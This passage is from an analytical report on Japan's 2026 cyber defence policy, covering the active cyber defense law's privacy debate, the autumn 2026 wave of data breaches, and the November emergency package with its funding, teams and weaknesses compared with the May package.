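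KDDI Research, part of a large telecoms group, distinguishes between data the state obtains with and without an agreement (*我が国における能動的サイバー防御法制の動向*, 2026). Designated operators and telecoms carriers must discuss an agreement if the government asks, unless they have a good reason not to, but they can decline to sign. Other organisations can also sign one and receive an analysis of threats to their systems in return. Without an agreement, the government may still require carriers to help it obtain data.

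Accounts of what the state may examine differ. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada says the law limits analysis to metadata (details such as addresses and times, but not the text of a message) from cross-border traffic and prohibits monitoring the content of domestic communications. But Jiji Press' *Japan to Begin Active Cyber Defense Operations in Oct* (2026) included communications within Japan, and Communications of the ACM's *Securing Japan from Online Attacks* described monitoring inside and outside the country. Watanabe's legal guide supports the narrower reading because it refers to certain communications connected with foreign countries.

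Critics object that even limited monitoring could violate Article 21 of the constitution, which protects the secrecy of communications. The state would collect data in peacetime, including data about people who aren't suspected of anything. Limiting collection to metadata only partly protects privacy, because a record that someone contacts a foreign cancer clinic every week reveals something private even if nobody reads the messages. AI also makes it easier to find such patterns and link them to a person.

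In reply, the government points to the limits in the law and to the oversight commission, which must approve data collection. Its draft basic policy for applying the law also has a section on respecting the secrecy of communications. The Asia Pacific Foundation said it was unclear how independent and effective the commission would be. Nobody can judge this from experience yet, because the government has not started using its powers to collect data.

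Rengo, a trade union confederation with seven million members, asked for clearer rules but did not reject the law. At an expert meeting in October 2025, it asked the government to explain in advance on what grounds and for what purpose it may collect protected communications, and how it would inform the public after a leak, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes. It also asked for training so that employees know what they must keep secret, since they could face penalties for a mistake. The government could meet these modest requests without weakening its defences.

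### What is voluntary, supervised and required

In the table, "supervised" means that officials set rules and check progress, but that the Unified Standard itself does not provide for fines.

| Status | Measure | Who it applies to | What happens if they do not comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | May advisories | Operators and software vendors | No penalty under the package |
| Voluntary | Threat hunting | Operators | No penalty |
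| Voluntary | Agreements to share communications data | Designated operators, carriers and other organisations | They can decline, but the first two must discuss it |
| Voluntary, with a duty to try | Documents about flaws that a minister requests | Suppliers of important systems | No fixed penalty |
| Supervised | Security rules based on the Unified Standard | Operators in 16 sectors | Depends on the laws of each sector |
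| Supervised | Yearly plans and revised sector rules | Supervising ministries | Review by the NCO |
| Legally required | Incident reports and registration of equipment | Designated operators that use important computers | Correction order, then a fine of up to 2 million yen |
| Legally required | Secrecy in the new council | Officials and council members | Up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 1 million yen |
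| Legally required | Reports of serious personal data leaks, such as those affecting more than 1,000 people | Any business that handles personal data | Advice or orders from the privacy regulator |

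## The attacks of autumn 2026 and the November emergency package

Businesses must report serious leaks of personal data to Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission. In the first 16 days of October 2026, five months after the ministries adopted Project YATA-Shield, the commission received 830 reports of unauthorised access, or about 52 a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). From April to June it had received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day.

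### What the figures count

The monthly number of reports passed 200 in July and kept rising, so the wave started before October. The commission received 2,094 reports between 1 April and 16 October, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year. The breaches exposed about 260 million personal records, more than twice Japan's population. That total counts a person once for each company their details leaked from.

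Most of the October breaches were fairly small, with 588 of the 830 affecting fewer than 100,000 people each. Four affected more than ten million people each, so together they exposed over 40 million records.

The number of reports probably exaggerates the number of break-ins. If intruders break into a company that sends marketing emails for 300 shops, each shop may have to report a leak of its customers' data, and the commission could receive 300 reports of one attack. Such cases are becoming more common as companies move their data to cloud services, according to Nippon.com. This doesn't reduce the harm to customers, but successful attacks may have increased much less than reports did.

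A private survey by MM Research Institute shows the same shift towards suppliers. Until the summer, the institute found fewer than ten breaches a month at providers of business cloud services, such as email distribution and customer analysis. In November it found 52, out of 237 breaches overall, according to Jiji Press' *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). The institute thinks attackers are deliberately choosing companies that hold personal data for many others.

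The dates of reported breaches also need careful interpretation, because companies must report within three to five days of discovering a breach, which may be months after the intruder entered. Some intruders discovered in October could have entered before the May package existed.

### The known victims

Dozens of companies and government agencies suffered break-ins, according to the Associated Press' *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks* (2026). The commission grouped the October cases by the number of people affected, so its totals do not show how many victims belonged to the 15 designated sectors.

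The food maker Nichirei suffered an attack in July, when the monthly count was just beginning to climb. Food production is not a designated sector, but logistics is, and Nichirei has a large refrigerated logistics business. The government had not named the logistics operators covered by the designation, so outsiders can't tell whether that business counted as critical infrastructure.

In September the government disclosed unauthorised access to the Government Solution Service, a computer platform that ministries share, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *政府、サイバー対策に予備費約100億円 デジタル庁分の9割は不正アクセスを受けたGSS向け* (2026). The May package had a separate measure for central government systems, so this is the clearest known breach of a system the package covered.

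On 13 November attackers hit KARTE, a Plaid service that businesses use to analyse their customers and send them information. The attack led to data breaches affecting about 2,200 companies, Jiji reported. Plaid is not a telecoms carrier or a broadcaster, so it appears to be outside the designated sectors, though some of its customers may well be in them.

A bank that used such a service could lose customer data even if it had patched all its own machines. The May advisory included a request that operators check their suppliers, but a bank can learn little from an annual questionnaire about what is currently happening on a supplier's server.

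### Who was behind the attacks

As of early December 2026, the Japanese government does not appear to have publicly blamed any group or country for the autumn cyberattacks. On 26 October, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said Japan would join international efforts to identify the attackers, according to Japan Today's *Takaichi vows swift response to wave of cyberattacks*. On 6 November, the head of the National Police Agency ordered a joint investigation of the large leaks of personal data, according to Sumahon's *AIにはAIで対抗を。日本政府が推奨、サイバー攻撃「緊急対策パッケージ」* (2026).

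A joint investigation makes sense whether or not the cases are connected. Police forces that compare evidence may link cases that looked separate. If they find no links, they will have learned that many groups were attacking Japan at once, which would be harder to stop.

The hacking group Qilin called Japan one of the countries with the weakest computer security in the world, according to News On Japan's *Japan's Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Exposed as AI-Powered Attacks Rise* (2026). The remark is poor evidence about Japanese security, because criminals who extort companies have an interest in frightening them. It also doesn't show that Qilin carried out the autumn attacks.

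### How much AI mattered

Researchers have found that hackers used AI in some attacks on Japanese targets (Gooding, 2026, *Cyberattacks Are Skyrocketing in Japan as Researchers Trace AI-Assisted Intrusions*). *Three Japan-Focused Cyberattacks Show How Hackers Use AI* (Paganini, 2026) describes three cases. AI helped the attackers work on a larger scale, but they still depended on their targets' old systems and weak security.

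AI's role in the wave as a whole is a reasonable suspicion. In mid-October, Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt struggling to address cyberattacks on companies* (2026) said that attackers were "believed" to have begun using AI. Nippon.com wrote that many of the breaches were "thought" to involve it. An expert quoted in a headline on ITmedia NEWS, which later carried *サイバー攻撃への緊急対策、「トップガン人材」チーム設立へ 予備費100億円支出* (2026), said it would be odder if the attackers were not using AI. They probably are, since other programmers use it. But this is an inference from what is likely, and three documented cases are a tiny part of a wave with 830 reports in 16 days.

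Better evidence of AI use will be hard to get. A victim's logs record what an intruder did and how fast, but a skilled person with ordinary scripts can also work fast. Investigators can be more certain if they seize the attacker's server and find a model's notes on it, or if an AI company recognises the activity in its own records. The company can't do this when the attacker runs an open-weight model.

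News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* (2026) offers an explanation for why Japan suffered so badly. The Japanese language used to protect companies from foreign hackers, who wrote clumsy emails and couldn't read the files they found. AI translates well enough to remove that protection. This explanation is plausible and fits the similar wave of attacks in South Korea in the same weeks, which Sim and Teo (2026) reported in *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed*. It can't be the whole explanation, because AI-assisted attacks also increased that autumn in Britain, which never had much of a language barrier.

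On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre found those attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and thought that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. The centre was not investigating the Japanese breaches, so its finding applies to Japan only by analogy. However, the Japanese government's own account supports a similar conclusion. It acknowledged in November that basic security had been inadequate in many recent cases, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Adopts Emergency Cybersecurity Package amid Data Breaches* (2026).

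Cheaper attacks can do a lot of damage even if attackers use the same flaws and stolen passwords as before. Suppose an attacker spends $5,000 worth of work on each target and succeeds once in ten attempts. Each success has to bring in $50,000 to cover the cost, so only fairly large companies are worth attacking. If AI cuts the cost per target to $500, a success needs to bring in only $5,000, and thousands of small companies become worth attacking.

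This differs somewhat from the danger officials emphasised in May, when they expected powerful models to uncover many unknown flaws. No one appears to have shown publicly that an attacker used Mythos, or a previously unknown flaw found by a similar model, in the Japanese breaches. It may have happened in a case that investigators have not yet explained. The public evidence so far points more to weak basic security and cheaper attacks.

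### From warnings to an emergency meeting

On 9 October the National Cybersecurity Office warned that an attack could come at any time, according to an ITmedia NEWS headline. Three days later, *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the ruling party was speaking of "a state of emergency in cyber space". The party called for a task force.

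Takaichi held an emergency meeting of ministers on 26 October and ordered them to compile measures by the end of the following week, according to Claims Journal's *Japan Takaichi Orders Cybersecurity Measures as Attacks Grow* (2026). She was especially concerned that criminals would use the stolen data to harm the people it described. Her instructions, which the prime minister's office published, included several that went beyond the May package:

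- Ministries should quickly collect information from victims in all the industries they supervise, not only from infrastructure operators.
- A victim should get the help it needs whichever public office it contacts first.
- The economy minister should make an existing security service for small companies easier to use, and send such companies information without waiting for them to ask.
- Ministers should bring forward AI checks of their own systems, with Japan AISI's help.

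The ministers adopted the emergency package on 6 November, 11 days after the order. The Cabinet Secretariat's agenda allotted half an hour for their meeting, so they presumably settled most of the content beforehand. Only senior officials had met to adopt Project YATA-Shield in May.

### Where the money went

On the morning of 6 November the cabinet released 9,959,133,000 yen (about $63 million) from the year's reserve fund. This covers only what ministries needed immediately, though news reports often gave it as the cost of the whole package. Takaichi told the finance minister and others to keep working on funding for the rest, according to the prime minister's office.

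The finance ministry's breakdown appears in *「サイバーセキュリティ緊急対策パッケージ」の中身* (2026), by the software developer Jxck:

| Purpose | Amount (yen) |
|---|---|
| Police equipment for cybersecurity | 4.1 billion |
| Security of Digital Agency systems | 3.8 billion |
| AI checks for flaws in important government systems | 2.0 billion |

Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported that about 3.45 billion yen of the Digital Agency's share is for the Government Solution Service. This government platform, which intruders had already entered, therefore receives more than a third of the emergency money.

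None of the three items directly funds a hospital, a waterworks or a private company. A small utility may benefit indirectly if the police catch its attacker or a government test finds a flaw in software it also uses. But the reserve money does not pay for the second administrator or the night-time maintenance contract that the utility lacked in May.

### Testing, rescue and investigation

The package has four parts: basic security with the help of AI, better information and investigation, action against attackers, and support for victims. Most of the new teams still had provisional names when the ministers adopted the package.

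| Team | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| "Top gun" team at IPA | Test systems by imitating attacks, with high-performance AI | End of November |
| Outreach team | Warn and advise organisations that attackers are likely to target | End of November |
| Public-private cyber rescue squad | Help companies in the first stage after an attack | End of March 2027 |
| Joint response team | Deal with incidents that threaten national security or society | None known |
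| Fast forensic force | Preserve logs and other evidence for the police | None known |

The "top gun" team would also train private security companies, give them a place to test systems with AI and develop tools for them. One team at IPA can test only a few organisations itself. At one company a week, it would reach 52 in a year, while 20 security companies it had trained, each testing one client a week, would reach 1,040. The quality of the tests would vary more, and small companies would have to pay for them unless the government subsidised them.

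The package calls for attention to the trustworthiness of the people IPA chooses for the team. They will learn where important systems are weak, so a dishonest member could do more harm than an ordinary hacker.

The forensic force addresses a common conflict after an attack. A hospital wants to erase and restart its infected servers, but the police need their logs to trace the attacker. If specialists copy the evidence in the first few hours, the hospital can start restoring its systems sooner. The rescue squad would meanwhile help it limit the damage. Jxck thought it was still unclear who would be on these similar-sounding teams and what they would do, but welcomed the attempt to keep them from getting in each other's way.

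Small companies are more likely to use the existing Cybersecurity Otasuketai ("helpers") service, which will add support for backups and recovery. The police, IPA and a network of business advice centres will take questions from companies, and local consumer centres will be the general starting point for individuals. The NCO opened a website listing contact points on 30 October. Jxck thought the contact points were probably the most important part of the package, because many companies under attack don't know whom to call.

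The package also asks organisations to delete personal data they don't need, which reduces the damage from attacks that no patch would stop. If a rental company checks a customer's driving licence and then deletes the image, an intruder can't steal it a year later. The privacy commission aims to revise its security guidelines in January 2027.

### Faster reports and blocked websites

On the day the ministers adopted the package, Takaichi also asked for faster reporting under a system that was five weeks old. She wanted the government to learn of attacks on designated infrastructure operators within hours if possible, and on the same day at the latest. Earlier draft guidance had allowed three to five days for most kinds of attack.

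A first message within hours might contain only the time, the affected system and a suspicious address, which would be enough for the NCO to warn other operators. But reporting this early would also produce more false alarms and take staff away from urgent work such as disconnecting servers. Sending a short alert first and a fuller report later would reduce the burden on staff. Takaichi set faster reporting as a goal, so it did not by itself change the operators' legal deadline.

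Takaichi told Toshiharu Furukawa, the minister responsible for cybersecurity, to consider revising the active cyber defense law so the government could gather information more effectively. She also asked for a study of how the NCO could detect suspicious traffic to private companies, as it already can for government bodies. Such detection would help companies that don't monitor their own networks, but it would give the state more information about private communications.

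Website blocking is more controversial. The ministers want a quick study of ways for telecoms carriers to stop people from reaching sites that display stolen personal data. Blocking could prevent some fraud and stalking, since a casual criminal might not look for another copy of the data. But more determined criminals could still look for one, and the site's owner can move the site to a new address. To block a site, a carrier also has to check which sites its customers are trying to reach. ITmedia NEWS notes a possible conflict with the constitutional secrecy of communications.

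### Progress by early December

The government had released the reserve money, opened the website and ordered the joint investigation by the end of the ministers' meeting on 6 November. The "top gun" team and the outreach team were both due by the end of November. The government does not appear to have announced since the meeting that either has started work, though they may have started without an announcement. The rescue squad is not due until the end of March.

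The breaches continued in the meantime. The attack on KARTE came a week after the package, too soon for any new team to have prevented it. MM Research counted 237 cases in November and the privacy commission counted 830 reports in half of October, but the two organisations count differently, so these figures cannot be used to judge whether breaches were declining.

### The two packages compared

The May package was meant mainly to prevent attacks on essential services. The November package keeps that aim but covers many more companies and adds help for victims. The table pairs each May measure with its closest November counterpart.

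| May measure | November counterpart |
|---|---|
| Cooperation with foreign governments and technology firms | Work with allies to identify attackers; cooperation with AI developers in friendly countries |
| Advisory to software vendors | No known equivalent; a study of risks in the supply of IT systems |
| Technical support from Japan AISI | Use of its expertise in AI checks of government systems |
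| Technology development | New tools for testing systems |
| High-performance AI for cyber response | "Top gun" team |
| Advisory to infrastructure operators | Same-day reports as a goal; tools and manuals for threat hunting |
| Finance first, then other sectors | Contact points for each industry; support for AI checks by local governments |
| Training for specialists | Training for security companies that test private clients |
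| Measures for government systems | About 5.8 billion yen for AI checks and Digital Agency systems |
| None | Rescue teams, police equipment, advice for individuals, deletion of unneeded data, a study of site blocking |

The biggest change in November was that the government promised to send people to help at least some victims, whereas in May it had mostly asked operators and vendors to act and left them to find the staff. It also set dates for three of the teams. The ministries had left out a separate measure for local governments in May, but the November package gave those governments a support team to help them use AI models to check for flaws.

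The packages overlap most in their advice on basic precautions. Tosu (2026), in *高市政権「サイバーセキュリティ緊急対策パッケージ」を策定、予備費から100億円*, explained the November measures to online shop managers, few of whom would have received the May advisory to infrastructure operators. This may have been the first time they were officially asked to take these precautions, even if infrastructure operators such as waterworks had already been asked.

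As far as the public evidence shows, the November package is weakest on software vendors. The government will invite security companies to join its information-sharing council, but these companies mostly observe attacks and don't write software such as hospital patient-record programs. The vendors that do write it still face no new deadline for patching flaws.

### Whether the first package failed

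The figures count only successful break-ins, not failed attempts, so the eightfold rise in reports does not show that Project YATA-Shield failed. Suppose 1,000 attacks on infrastructure operators in May led to 20 breaches, and 8,000 attacks in October led to 80. Breaches would have quadrupled even though the operators had become better at defending themselves, with the share of attacks that succeeded falling from 2% to 1%.

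The commission's figures also cover the whole economy. Leaks at an online shop that never received the May advisory are not evidence of whether the advisory worked for railways. The figures count only leaks of personal data, whereas the package was meant above all to keep essential services running. They would not include an attack that stopped a water pump without exposing anyone's data.

The simultaneous wave of attacks in South Korea is another reason for caution in judging the package, since it suggests that something outside Japanese policy made attacks more common. Even so, Japan might have suffered less with a better package. An autumn without infrastructure failures would not prove that the package had succeeded either, because attackers who wanted personal data to sell had little reason to attack a pumping station.

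There is better evidence for two narrower criticisms. The first is that the May package was slow to improve basic security. The government itself found poor basic measures in many of the autumn cases, and Jxck noticed design mistakes and outdated software in the incidents that had become public. But many of these victims were ordinary companies that the package did not cover, so the criticism applies fully only to cases such as the Government Solution Service. Even there, the public does not know how or when the intruders got in, and they may have used a method that the May advisory would not have stopped.

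The second criticism, which has stronger evidence behind it, concerns the package's scope. Officials organised the May package around sectors, while the attackers went after companies that hold data for many sectors. A cloud company with 2,000 clients may matter more to the country than a medium-sized port operator, yet it received no advisory as an infrastructure operator. It might have counted as a software vendor, but the advisory for vendors was mainly about finding and fixing flaws in products. The ministries already told operators to check their suppliers, so they could have foreseen this problem, although the rise in breaches at such companies from fewer than ten a month to 52 would have been hard to predict.

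The government could learn much more from the incident reports it now receives. For each designated operator that was breached, officials could record whether the attackers used a known flaw, how long a patch had been available and whether the operator had carried out the nine basic measures. They could then compare these operators with similar ones that attackers had tried and failed to enter. Publishing only the totals would show how much the May advice had helped without telling attackers which operators were still weak.
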